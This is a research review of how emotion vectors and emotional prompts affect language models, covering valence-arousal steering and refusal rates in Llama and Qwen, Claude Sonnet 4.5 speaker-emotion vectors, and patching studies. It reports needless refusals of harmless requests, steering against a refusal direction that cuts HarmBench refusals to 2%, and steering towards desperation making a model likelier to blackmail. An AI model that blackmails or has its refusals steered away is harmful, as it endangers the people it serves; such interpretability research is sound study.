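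Strong steering can also make a model produce degenerate text, which lowers the refusal rate because nonsense doesn't count as a refusal. In Llama, fewer than 2% of outputs were degenerate at strengths up to 0.20, but the largest effects came at more than twice that strength. At +0.30, the refusal rate on HarmBench was still about 60%. Qwen3-8B barely responded except at much higher strengths. At +3.00, its refusal rate had fallen from 89.5% to 67%, but 17% of its outputs were degenerate, which could account for much of the fall. The result for Qwen3-14B is more convincing because it showed the same fall with only 0.5% of outputs degenerate.

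Steering towards negative emotions seems especially prone to this problem. Choi and Weber steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model along the direction that separates joy from anger, and three people rated the resulting sentences. Joyful sentences averaged 8.5 out of 10 for coherence, and angry ones averaged 2.4. About 40% of the recognisable words in the angry sentences were expletives. The raters agreed that the tone was very negative, but a model producing garbled profanity is unlikely to be in the same state as one answering an upset user. The drop in HarmBench refusals under strongly negative valence might have a similar cause, although Sun and colleagues attribute it to the arousal that comes with valence steering.

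### Fifteen pieces of bad news

To connect steering with prompting, Sun and colleagues put each of 15 negative sentences in front of 750 requests and projected the resulting activation shifts onto the two axes. Every sentence lowered valence and arousal and increased refusals. The largest effect was a shift of −0.11 in valence and −0.07 in arousal, with refusals rising 30 percentage points from a baseline of 34%.

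The sentences listed in the appendix are, in this report's terms, very short emotional situations rather than emotional appeals. They include "Your friend Bob is dead", "Your career is completely ruined" and "Every bridge you had has been burned". Oddly, the misfortune befalls "you", presumably the model. Sun and colleagues attribute the sentences to the EmotionPrompt paper, but they match a set from a later paper by the same group, *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The group wrote them as "negative life events" for EmotionAttack, a method meant to make models perform worse.

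There is much less evidence about what the career sentence and other appeals do internally. Li and colleagues averaged the embeddings (numerical representations) of their appeals and decoded the average back into text at different layers of a Llama 2 model. The decoded text was nonsense, but adding the strings from the last layers to a prompt improved performance, even in GPT-4. They liken the effect to dopamine in the brain's reward system. But they didn't compare the average with any emotion direction, so we can't tell from this result whether an appeal moves a model along valence or arousal.

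The description of the prefix test doesn't name the benchmark behind the 750 requests, but they probably came from all three combined. OKTest has 300 questions, XSTest has 250 harmless ones, and a standard HarmBench set has 200 requests. Weighting Llama's refusal rates of 20%, 8% and 86.5% by the size of each set gives 34%, the same as the baseline. If the requests did come from these sets, the increase came almost entirely from harmless requests, because refusing every HarmBench request would have added less than four points. The worst prefix must then have raised the refusal rate on harmless questions from about 15% to at least 50%.

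That is a large effect for one sentence, but it may partly reflect how the classifier counted refusals. A model that has just read about a death might offer condolences and never get to the question. The classifier could easily have counted that reply as a refusal, even though it would be a reasonable response to a confusing message.

A comparison with unemotional sentences would help, because any irrelevant statement before a request might change the model's behavior, and the 34% baseline appears to come from requests with no added sentence. Li and colleagues had already written suitable controls, such as a sentence about a school library extending its opening hours.

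Happy sentences would make an even better control, because of an awkward result in the same appendix. Besides the two axes, Sun and colleagues tested six of the original emotion vectors on HarmBench, where the baseline was 86.5%. At a strength of 0.30, all six raised the refusal rate:

| Vector added | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Sadness | 98.5% |
| Disgust | 98.0% |
| Anger | 97.5% |
| Joy | 95.5% |
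| Excitement | 93.8% |
| Fear | 92.5% |

The joy and excitement vectors increased refusals, although their positions on the plane, pleasant and highly aroused, predict fewer. This is probably because the original vectors still contain whatever emotional text has in common. The plane lacks this common part because the researchers subtracted the mean of the 27 vectors before deriving the two axes. If the common part makes models refuse, then "Your friend Bob is dead" could increase refusals simply by being emotional, and its shift towards low valence would be incidental. Testing "Your friend Bob has won the lottery" would separate the two explanations, because it should reduce refusals if position on the plane determines the effect and increase them if the common part does.

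### Lexical mediation

Sun and colleagues propose that emotion directions affect refusal through what they call lexical mediation. Refusals tend to open with a small set of words expressing apology or inability, and helpful answers with a different set. A language model chooses its next word by comparing the final activation with a vector for each word in its vocabulary. If the vectors for refusal words lie on the unpleasant side of the valence-arousal plane, moving the activation in that direction makes those words more likely, and a reply that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. On this account, bad news in the prompt and a steering vector both affect refusal by changing the probability of a few opening words.

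Several word-level tests fit the proposal. The two groups of words lie in different regions of the plane, steering changes their odds in the expected direction, and neurons that promote refusal words tend to point towards negative valence. Switching off those neurons slightly reduces refusals.

Other details fit less well. The two groups of words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, yet steering along arousal controlled refusal more reliably. The test that should have been the most direct also had a problem. The researchers fixed the scores of the typical opening words at their unsteered values. Without steering, this should change nothing, but the refusal rate collapsed, so the procedure must have disturbed the replies in some other way. With the scores fixed, steering towards low arousal still raised the refusal rate, and by more than when the scores were free. The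 sizes of these increases are hard to compare because refusal was already near its ceiling in the free condition, but some of the effect evidently didn't pass through those words. Sun and colleagues say that other mechanisms may be at work.

All of these tests also used steering or unmodified prompts, and none used the bad-news sentences. We can be fairly sure that those sentences changed the odds of the opening words, because they caused more refusals and refusals open with those words. But anything that causes refusals, such as an illegal request or a message too muddled to answer, also makes the model more likely to start with an apology. This shared effect on the opening words is therefore no evidence that two causes of refusal act on the same representations earlier in the model's processing.

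### Whether the axes carry the effect of the prompt

The prefix test establishes sharing in the weakest of the four senses, that the same two probes respond to both the sentences and steering. The rest of the shift the sentences cause remains unmeasured and could be large, since even the differences among emotions take up more than two dimensions. Choi and Weber estimated that the distances among 20 emotion categories in a Gemma model have about 17 effective dimensions, though they think part of that spread is noise.

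The unmeasured part includes the most obvious route to a refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses. Sun and colleagues found that this direction is at an angle of 86.5° to their valence-arousal plane, so only 0.4% of its squared length lies within the plane. Steering Llama against the refusal direction at a strength of 0.30 cut refusals on HarmBench to 2%, compared with 59% under arousal steering at the same strength. A sentence of bad news might move the model far along the refusal direction, and that movement would barely show up in measurements of valence and arousal.

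*EmoRSS* (2026) studies needless refusals caused by emotional language. It identifies a refusal subspace from ordinary requests, then compares plain and emotional versions of 512 requests within it. This is a good test of whether emotional wording affects the internal representations involved in refusal. It can't establish that the wording does so through valence and arousal, because the subspace is derived from requests, not emotions.

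*Negative Before Positive* (2026) links emotional text to steering more closely than the prefix test does. It used patching in three small models to find the layers that carry the valence of a text, then steered neutral prompts at those layers with a direction taken from good news. Adding the direction shifted the prompts' average valence towards positive, and reversing it shifted most of them towards negative. So a direction taken from emotional text can be enough to change the valence of neutral prompts. Steering neutral prompts can't show whether emotional text needs that direction to have its effect.

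Sun and colleagues report no experiment that blocks their axes while a bad-news sentence is in the prompt. It would be fairly easy to run. Let h be an activation with the sentence present and h₀ the activation at the same token of the request without it. Then

h′ = h − [(h − h₀)·w(V)] w(V) − [(h − h₀)·w(A)] w(A)

returns valence and arousal to their original values and leaves the rest of the sentence's effect in place. Doing this at every layer and throughout the reply would keep later layers from restoring the shift. If refusals fell from 64% back to about 34%, the plane would be carrying the effect. If they stayed near 64%, the movement along the axes would be a side effect of reading something sad.

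The reverse experiment would add only the measured shift, −0.11 in valence and −0.07 in arousal, to requests without a prefix. The existing steering results can't replace this experiment because steering at −0.07 adds that amount at each of Llama's 32 layers, so the total displacement could be many times larger than the one the prefix caused.

If these experiments succeeded and lexical mediation turned out to be right, emotional prompts and steering vectors would share an internal representation, but it wouldn't amount to an adopted emotion. The model would be more likely to open with an apology because apologies lie near sad text in its activations. A user who mentioned a bereavement while comparing phone contracts might get a gloomier first sentence or no answer, but if the model did answer, there would be no reason to expect a different recommendation.

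In Llama, arousal steering at strengths up to 0.10 changed accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by at most one percentage point. Zhao and colleagues found similarly small changes when they put emotional statements before school mathematics problems. Both results are compatible with a shared mechanism that acts only on emotionally coloured words, but also with two unrelated mechanisms.

Steering's effect on sycophancy is harder to explain by lexical mediation, because the questions on politics are multiple-choice and a letter such as A or B has no obvious emotional connotation. Steering may influence which view the model endorses as well as how it words a reply. Sun and colleagues report the effect of the bad-news sentences only on refusal. If the sentences work through the same state as steering towards low valence and low arousal, they should also make the model agree with its users less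 often.

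## Claude Sonnet 4.5: the user's emotion and the emotion of the reply

When "Your friend Bob is dead" moves a model towards low valence, the model could be representing the sadness of someone in the text or of the reply it is about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues separated the two in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using emotion vectors taken from stories. These vectors followed the user's emotion during the user's message and switched to the emotion of the reply just before the reply began. While writing the reply, the model represented the user's emotion along other directions, nearly at right angles to these vectors. A steering vector for fear may therefore match the model's representation of the current speaker's fear but largely miss its representation of the user's fear during the reply.

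### Vectors from stories

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* gives the total as 205,200 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Sonnet 4.5 had to convey nervousness through details such as sweaty palms and drumming fingers. This ban answers much of the objection to the Llama vectors, which were derived from instructions that named the emotion.

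Sonnet 4.5 then read the stories, and the researchers averaged its activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Subtracting the mean over all the emotions gave one vector for each. Some of the vectors also responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To clean them, the researchers collected activations on deliberately flat dialogues, such as questions about geography or code without any pleasantries. They found the principal components u(1) to u(m) that together explain half the variance in those activations, and removed them from every vector:

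v′(e) = v(e) − Σ (v(e)·u(i)) u(i)

Directions along which unemotional text varies a lot are unlikely to be specific to emotion. Removing them mostly reduced noise between tokens, and the main findings held without this step. The researchers generally took readings about two thirds of the way through the model, except when comparing layers.

These vectors came from stories about characters, so they initially represented emotions that the model had read about. Steering shows that they can apply to anyone. The researchers asked "How does he feel?" without saying who "he" was, and started the answer with "He feels". Under the sad vector, the model described someone sitting on the floor of an empty room. Under the angry vector, it described clenched fists and bared teeth. When the question was "How do you feel?", the vectors still made the matching emotion word more likely, but the continuations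 showed the emotion less clearly and often expressed doubt about whether the model feels anything. When asked "What just happened?", the steered model didn't recount events from the stories, so the vectors encode more than the stories' plots.

### The user's full stop and the Assistant colon

In a first test, the vectors activated as expected on twelve everyday messages that imply an emotion without naming it. A message about an eviction notice, for example, activated "desperate" at the Assistant colon. For most of these messages, though, the user's emotion was similar to the tone of a fitting reply.

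The researchers therefore wrote eight messages for which a fitting reply would differ in tone from the user's message. One user has put a whole retirement fund into a cryptocurrency a coworker recommended. Another plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep, and a third complains that the last response was useless. Every message ends with "What do you think?"

The researchers compared the probe values at the full stop near the end of the user's message with those at the colon after "Assistant". The correlation was only 0.11, so the emotions that were strong at the full stop barely predicted which ones would be strong a few tokens later. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases. The researchers then had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the probe values over them. These averages correlated at 0.87 with the values at the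 colon, compared with 0.59 for the values at the user's full stop. For example, the reply to the user who had just put everything into cryptocurrency began "I'm concerned about this decision", which did not match the user's mood.

These numbers rest on eight messages that the researchers chose for their mismatch, so 0.11 doesn't tell us how independent the two readings are in ordinary conversation. The three correlations also barely fit together. If they all came from the same data, the correlation between the full stop and the reply could be no higher than

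0.11 × 0.87 + √((1 − 0.11²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.59

and it would reach that value only if the full stop and the colon together predicted the reply perfectly. More likely, the 0.11 covers a different set of emotions or uses a different scaling. The comparison between 0.87 and 0.59 is safer because both come from one analysis, and it is the one that supports treating the colon as a reading of the coming tone.

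A transcript from Anthropic's evaluations shows the same switch. A user writes, with many exclamation marks, about how exciting it is to talk to an AI. The "happy" vector is active during both the message and the reply. The "calm" vector is almost inactive during the message but active at the colon before the reply and in the measured reply itself.

A model that processes the user's emotion as content would show this pattern, as in the passport example. The model also prepares an emotion of its own, or at least a representation of one, but as a response to the user's emotion rather than a copy of it.

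### From early to late layers

The difference between the full stop and the colon would mean little if the vectors responded only to emotional vocabulary, so the researchers also compared the vectors' activity across layers. In one test, the user writes, "I feel really great right now", reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ only in the first digit of the dose, which is 1,000 mg in one and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. At that digit, the early layers showed no systematic difference between the versions. In the late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the overdose on the user's remaining words and at the Assistant colon, where the difference was sharpest.

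Nobody in that message is terrified, and the user is delighted. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the reading reflects the model's assessment of the situation, even though it occurs on the user's words. A fear reading during the user's message may therefore not be the user's fear, since the model can apparently represent a situation as frightening before anyone in the text is afraid.

Three other tests found that late layers use more of the context:

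| Text | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| A marriage has been "really good" or "really hard" lately, followed by an identical sentence about an anniversary party | "Happy" differs mainly at the word "good" or "hard" | The difference continues into the identical sentence and is large at the Assistant colon |
| The user is feeling an emotion, or is *not* feeling it | The emotion word gives a similar reading in both | The reading for the negated version drops to near zero |
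| One person feels one emotion and a friend feels another, and the text then mentions both again | A word such as "her" gives a low reading for that person's emotion | That person's emotion returns, while the other person's stays low |

The last result, from 16 scenarios, suggests that the model ties each emotion to a person and retrieves it when the text refers to that person again. The researchers call the early-middle layers "sensory", representing the emotion of the current phrase, and the middle-late layers "action", representing the emotion relevant to the upcoming words.

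This affects the layer at which a prompt and a vector should be compared. The model needs many layers to work out a prompt's emotion, because it has to account for negation and dosage and identify whose emotion it is, whereas a vector added in the later layers doesn't need this processing. A comparison at an early layer would find a mismatch even if the prompt and the vector led to exactly the same final state. A match there could be just as misleading, because "I'm not angry" and "I'm angry" look alike at the word "angry" until later layers take the "not" into account.

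### Vectors for two speakers

If the model represents both the user's emotion and the Assistant's, it needs some way to keep them apart. To find out how, Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write dialogues between a person and an AI, assigning each an emotion at random. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then computed four kinds of vector, depending on whose emotion they sorted the dialogues by and whose turn they took the activations from. The four turned out to form two groups:

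| | During the user's turns | During the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The vector for the user's anger during the user's turns was very similar to the vector for the Assistant's anger during the Assistant's turns. Both represent the anger of whoever is speaking. The two vectors for the listener's anger were also very similar to each other. But the vector for an emotion in the speaker was nearly orthogonal to the vector for the same emotion in the listener.

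The emotions had almost the same arrangement within each group, with the same ones close together and the same ones far apart. The toy example with joy, grief and rage therefore occurs in a real model. Comparing only the arrangements would suggest that the user's fear and the speaker's own fear share a representation, even though their directions hardly overlap.

The story vectors resembled the present-speaker vectors more than they resembled the other-speaker vectors. On the twelve everyday messages, readings from the story and present-speaker vectors agreed fairly well (average R² of 0.66 across emotions), but much less well for "calm" and "loving".

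Neither group is specific to the user or the Assistant. The researchers got highly similar vectors when they replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogues as a story that the Assistant was telling. They found no significant representation specific to the Assistant, although they can't rule out that their method missed one.

The researchers steered the model with present-speaker and other-speaker emotion vectors after a bare "Hi, Claude." With the present-speaker vector for fear, the reply was frightened: "I don't know what to do. I don't know who to tell." With the other-speaker vector for fear, the model reassured the user, "You're safe." Steering towards the other speaker's anger produced an apology, and steering towards the other speaker's nervousness produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help." These are single examples,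 and many of the others are hard to interpret, such as the other-speaker vector for surprise, which produced a welcome to a luxury car dealership. Where the effect is clear, it is what we would expect if the model had registered the user's emotion and was reacting to it.

An emotion that the model reads as content can change the reply a great deal, and in a different direction from an emotion it adopts. A causal effect from an emotional prompt is therefore not enough to show that the model adopted the emotion, even when the effect runs through an emotion representation.

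The appendix of the paper looks at how the two groups overlap. It lists the present-speaker vectors closest to each of six other-speaker vectors, and most of the pairings make sense as reactions:

| The other speaker is | Closest present-speaker vectors, with cosine |
|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry 0.355, guilty 0.338, docile 0.332 |
| Afraid | Valiant 0.268, paranoid 0.251, vigilant 0.219 |
| Nervous | Impatient 0.331, grumpy 0.315, irritated 0.301 |
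| Proud | Amazed 0.293, surprised 0.293, thankful 0.271 |
| Loving | Grief-stricken 0.297, heartbroken 0.261, overwhelmed 0.230 |
| Happy | Astonished 0.304, disgusted 0.291, horrified 0.270 |

The last row is odd, because an assistant should not respond to nervous users with irritation. The entry for fear also includes "afraid" itself, at 0.205, which the researchers tentatively call emotional contagion. Suppose a panicked message moved the activation exactly along the other-speaker vector for fear. Its cosine with the present-speaker vector would then be 0.205, and only about 4% of its squared length would lie along that vector. A researcher who compared the prompt with an ordinary fear vector might conclude that the message had barely evoked fear, even though the model had represented the fear clearly and attributed it to the user.

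The comparison could even have the wrong sign. Across all emotions, higher arousal in the other speaker went with lower arousal in the present-speaker vectors (r = −0.47), while valence showed no such relationship (r = 0.07). If this pattern carries over to real conversations, an agitated user might lower the reply's arousal, while steering with the same emotion raises it. This evidence comes only from the geometry of the vectors, though. The researchers point out that the model writing the dialogues may have produced more convincing ones when the two randomly assigned emotions suited each other, which would build natural reactions into the vectors.

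### The search for a lasting emotional state

All of these vectors track the emotion that matters for the current or upcoming words. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a signal that would show what a speaker feels at every token, even when the emotion isn't relevant to the words there. They collected dialogues in which a preamble states a character's emotion and the character then expresses it, hides it or talks about something else. They used a single linear classifier to identify the emotion from activations during the character's turns, with 15 emotions to choose from and a chance accuracy of 6.7%.

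| What the character does | Accuracy on unseen examples |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it and displays another | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 82.6% |

The probe was accurate, but the researchers came to distrust it after running it on a large collection of ordinary documents. Its readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

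Another reason for suspicion is that in four of the five conditions, a model wrote the character's lines knowing what the character was supposed to feel, so hints could have slipped into the wording. For the neutral topics, the researchers attached preambles to unemotional dialogues, whose wording couldn't depend on the emotion, and accuracy fell by about half, to 38.6%. That is still nearly six times chance, so the activations retain some trace of the preamble.

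The researchers also built vectors only from dialogues in which a character hides an emotion. In one, a man called Cameron is privately desperate after missing a third promotion, but calmly tells a colleague that the person promoted is "a good fit". If Sonnet 4.5 kept its representation of desperation active while Cameron spoke calmly, the resulting vector should resemble the desperation vector built from stories. The similarity was very low for all the emotions tested. Instead, the vectors for negative emotions responded to signs of concealment, such as "I am not angry" from someone who had reason to be. When the researchers steered with the fear vector, a character under a death threat said, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." They named these vectors emotion deflection vectors.

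When users insulted the Assistant, the deflection vector for anger was active during its calm replies, but the story vector for anger wasn't. Insults therefore seem to make the model represent anger as something the reply leaves out. This differs from simply reading the user's anger or adopting it, and is quite different from the state an anger steering vector creates. The deflection vectors also responded to some very positive messages, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain, so this interpretation may need revising.

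### Decodable or in force

Zhang and Zhong seem to have found the persistence that Sofroniew and colleagues did not. They had two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, answer emotional messages in up to 512 tokens. They trained a probe to identify the emotion of the user's message from a reply token's activation and position. The probe could still detect the emotion 400 tokens into the reply, the furthest they tested. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy, surprise and disgust faded sooner.

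The two studies are compatible, because Zhang and Zhong decoded the user's emotion, whereas the failed search was for a state belonging to the speaker. The other-speaker vectors come from averages over the Assistant's turns, so Sonnet 4.5 also carries information about the user's emotion while it replies.

But an emotion can be decodable without appearing in the reply. Zhang and Zhong also had a larger model classify the emotion that each reply expressed. When the user was angry, the Qwen model's reply was angry 18% of the time and the Llama model's 16%. Disgust was matched 14% and 8% of the time, and joy 81% and 58%. Anger was thus among the emotions that stayed decodable longest and among those least likely to show in the reply.

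The user's anger may still have kept the replies patient and soothing, as Zhang and Zhong suggest. But then the probe might be detecting the soothing tone rather than a stored record of the anger. It could also be using the subject matter, since a reply about a dishonest landlord is more likely to follow an angry message than a joyful one. To check, one could place the same reply after an unemotional message and run the probe again. If it still detected anger, the information would be coming from the reply's own words.

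*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used a measure more closely related to force. It derived a direction for each emotion and compared how far the user's message and the model's reply extended along it. The reply preserved the alignment only partly, and the decline was largest for negative emotions. Negative emotions therefore remain detectable by a trained classifier for longest, even though the reply's alignment with the message falls most for them. Both can be true because a reply to an angry user can be easy to recognise without being angry. The paper also found that emotionally relevant words received 1.89 times their expected share of attention while the model wrote its reply. That fits the idea that the model draws on those words as it writes and doesn't need to keep the emotion active at every token.

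Sofroniew and colleagues' work on preferences shows more directly that information can be present in a model without having much effect on its behavior. They gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities to choose between and measured how active the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors were on the words describing each activity. These measurements predicted the model's preferences about equally well at every layer, but adding the vectors to the same words changed the preferences strongly only in the middle layers. A probe at a late layer would have detected the emotion even though altering it there made little difference to the preferences.

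### A model writing a character

Sofroniew and colleagues attribute these findings to how language models are trained. Claude first learned to track people's emotions in order to predict human writing, and later training gave it a particular character to write, the Assistant. On this account, the model keeps track of everyone's emotions and uses the current speaker's to write the next line, as an author would. When Claude tells a story, the vectors represent the characters' emotions and may return to representing the Assistant's at the end. In a summary, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

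Several results fit this explanation. Replacing "Assistant" with "Person 2" hardly changes the vectors. The readings at the colon after "Assistant" were also similar before and after the training that turned the model into an assistant (r = 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones). That training made the Assistant gloomier and less exuberant, but the shift was mostly uniform across situations. The Assistant, like any character, can also have an emotion that nobody else in the text has. When a user referred to an attached contract that didn't exist, the "surprised" vector stayed low during the request and spiked when the model identified the file as missing.

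Under this explanation, the model would adopt an emotion from the prompt in its reply if it assigned that emotion to the character whose reply it is writing. "Always reply in anger" makes the Assistant an angry character, whereas a panicked user's emotion already belongs to someone else. This could be one reason vectors reproduced the effect of emotion instructions so well in Llama, but it gives no reason to expect the same for emotional situations.

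All of this would also be true of a model that only attributes emotions and never has any, even in a functional sense. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that existing experiments don't adequately separate functional pleasure and displeasure from the attribution of such states to others, or from role-play. The lack of any representation specific to the Assistant makes them harder to separate. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes an interpretation in which vectors used for fictional characters, users and the model alike are evidence of what a model has learned to imitate.

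Some of the steering results support this objection. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector to the words about defrauding elderly people of their savings, the model called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". The simplest explanation is that the vector made the model read the activity as something pleasant. In that case, steering changed the model's choices by changing how it read the text, without involving a mood. The sad man on the floor of an empty room looks like another example.

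Sofroniew and colleagues answer that the Assistant is the character whose actions have consequences, so it matters little in practice whether its emotions are "just" simulation. Steering towards desperation makes the model more likely to commit blackmail, whatever we call the resulting state. This is a convincing account of why the vectors matter, but it doesn't show whether a user's desperation would have the same effect, because the steering vector represents the desperation of whoever is speaking.

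Other critics require more than an effect on outputs as evidence of emotion. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that human fear reorganises thinking by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and preparing the body to act, and lasts long enough to shape a whole episode. They see nothing like this in Claude and regard the vectors as representations of emotion concepts. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, takes the milder view that steering provides strong evidence that the model uses the representations, but not that they cause the coordinated changes in appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act that characterise emotion.

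A transformer computes its attention afresh from the current activations, so adding a fear vector could well change which words it attends to. This weakens Goldenberg and Gross's argument that attention can't narrow because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. Researchers could measure whether the model attends to fewer words, or mostly to threats, but Sofroniew and colleagues didn't. Goldenberg and Gross's point about duration is stronger, given the failed search for a lasting state.

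A model helping a panicked user choose between two phone contracts could adopt the user's panic without keeping it active, by retrieving the panic each time it compared the contracts. Conversely, the other-speaker vector for fear could stay strongly active throughout the reply without changing the recommendation.

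## Patching and removal tests on models reading emotional text

Even if a probe detects a user's fear throughout a reply, the model may not be using that information. To test whether it is, researchers have to change the model's activations while it processes an emotional text and check whether its answer changes. Most such experiments ask the model to identify the emotion or sentiment of a text, so they concern how it reads emotions rather than how it expresses them. In these tasks, an emotional text and an emotion vector can lead to the same answer from about the middle layers onwards. It is much less clear that the text works through the vector's direction.

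### Swapping activations between texts

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) uses people's short accounts of events they had experienced, each labelled with the emotion the writer reported. For example, "A housemate came at me with a knife" is labelled fear, and "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labelled pride. The model is asked which emotion each text implies. The prompt includes two worked examples (joy at a birth, sadness at a dog's death) and ends with "Answer:", so the next token is the model's answer.

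Ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters chose among 13 labels, including "neutral". They agreed with the writers at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers and about 7% for guessing. The researchers kept only the texts that a model had labelled correctly.

They then ran a model on two texts with different emotions and copied activations at the last token from one run (the source) into the other (the target). If the copied activations carry the emotion, the model should answer "fear", the source text's emotion, after reading the target text about the cobbler. The researchers copied five neighbouring layers at a time and tested the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs separately.

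In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, copying the residual stream in the early layers had no effect. From about layer 10 onwards, the answer usually matched the copied activations. This is expected in the last layers, where the residual stream has to contain the answer in some form. The attention outputs are more informative, because copying them worked only around layers 9 to 11. Copying the MLP outputs worked in slightly later layers, but also not in the final ones. Tak and colleagues conclude that a few attention layers collect emotional information from the text and bring it to the last token, where the MLPs process it. The other nine models showed the same pattern.

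The removal tests gave consistent results. When the researchers replaced attention outputs with zeros, accuracy fell most around layers 9 to 11. Beyond layer 10, switching off a whole attention layer at every token had little effect, so the last token's representation must already have contained the information needed for the answer.

A control task kept the prompt format but had the model give the first word of each text. The attention outputs of the final layers mattered most for this task, so the middle layers aren't simply where the model prepares any answer. But the model can repeat a word without judging what the text means. If it had to name the topic of each text, the same middle layers might matter just as much, and they would then be less specific to emotion than the control suggests.

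### Adding an emotion vector at different depths

Tak and colleagues also tried to change the answer by steering. They trained a linear probe to identify the emotion and used its weights for each emotion as that emotion's vector. Adding this vector in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B didn't work, but adding it after layer 9 worked much better, especially at high strengths.

The researchers' explanation is that later layers overwrite an early change. This fits the patching results, since attention around layer 10 would bring in the text's real emotion regardless of what the last token contained before. But the early vectors may also have been poor. In the early layers, linear probes identified emotions less accurately, and a small neural network did considerably better than the probes, so a single direction may not capture an emotion well at that depth.

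The text and the vector thus produce the answer "fear" differently. Attention carries the text's emotion from the words about the knife to the last token, while the vector bypasses this step. From about layer 10, either can determine the answer. However, Tak and colleagues didn't test whether the text still determines the answer once the vector's direction is removed. They also didn't compare the copied activation with the vector in size and direction.

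At this depth, both interventions might also affect only the model's next word. A direction that makes "fear" more likely as the next word would pass the steering test even if it was unrelated to how the model represented the event.

Another of their experiments makes this less likely. In psychology, an appraisal is a judgement about an event, such as how pleasant it was or whether someone else caused it. The writers had rated their own events on several appraisals, and the researchers found a direction for each one. Adding the pleasantness direction at layer 9 led the model to answer "joy" and "pride" more often. Adding the direction for someone else's responsibility produced more "anger", and subtracting it produced more "guilt". Raising pleasantness while lowering the other person's responsibility produced "pride" but no "joy".

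"Pleasant" wasn't one of the possible answers, so the appraisal directions can't have worked merely by making the model more likely to output their names. They seem to have changed how the model judged the event. But they overlap with the emotion vectors, so adding pleasantness may partly have amounted to adding joy.

### Emotional scenes without emotion words

Tests of how models read emotional text, like tests of how they express emotion, have trouble separating an emotion from its name. Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* argues that the commonly used text collections all contain emotion words, including the one Tak and colleagues used. That is probably too sweeping, since Tak and colleagues' knife and cobbler examples name no emotion. In their experiments, emotion words appear mainly in the prompt's worked examples and the answers.

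Keeman's earlier study, *Whether, Not Which*, compared 80 texts containing emotion words with 96 vignettes that contain none. One vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a photo and a small urn across from it. A reader recognises the grief at once, but a program that counts emotion words would not detect it.

Keeman tested Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. In every model, probes separated the vignettes perfectly from their neutral counterparts within the first 40% of the layers. Keeman also ran a probe on 24 detailed descriptions of subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, and it classified none of them as emotional, so the probes weren't just detecting vivid writing.

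Identifying which of eight emotions a vignette conveyed was harder. Keeman measured this with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example of an emotion above a random example of something else. Scores were at least 0.999 for the texts with emotion words and between 0.93 and 0.99 for the vignettes, with the lowest scores in the smallest model. The lack of emotion words may not explain the whole difference, because the vignettes are also long third-person scenes by a clinical psychologist, while in the other texts ordinary people describe their own experiences. Adding one emotion word to each vignette would isolate the effect of the word.

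Probes trained on the vignettes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words, and probes trained on those texts scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes. The models must therefore represent a named emotion and a situation that evokes it in partly the same way. In four of the six models, activations still clustered more by kind of text than by emotion. This is consistent with the probe scores because a probe doesn't use most directions in the activation space.

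### Patches between different emotions

Keeman tested whether the two kinds of text are interchangeable by copying activations between them, using the same question format as Tak and colleagues. A patch counted as a success if the model's answer shifted towards the emotion of the source text. The table gives the success rates in the best layer for three of the models.

| Source and target | Llama 1B, assistant | Llama 8B, assistant | Gemma 9B, base |
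|---|---|---|---|
| Both with emotion words | 75.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Both vignettes | 44.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Words into vignette, same emotion | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Words into vignette, different emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Patches between different emotions succeeded more often than patches between matching ones. Keeman takes this to mean that a patch transfers a general signal that the text is emotionally charged, not a particular emotion, and that the model then determines the category from the vignette it is processing.

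Such a signal would matter for steering because it might be the common part that made both the joy and the sadness vectors increase refusals in Sun and colleagues' experiments. But this conclusion doesn't follow from the stated measure of success. If the source text is about rage and the vignette is about grief, a shift towards the source emotion is a shift towards "rage", so a success rate of 100% would mean that the category was transferred every time.

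Keeman's interpretation holds only if the model answered "grief", the vignette's own emotion. Elsewhere, the study describes the patch as improving the accuracy of the model's answers, so the scoring may have used the vignette's emotion. But then a patch that did nothing would also count as a success whenever the model would have answered correctly without it, and we would need to know how often that was the case.

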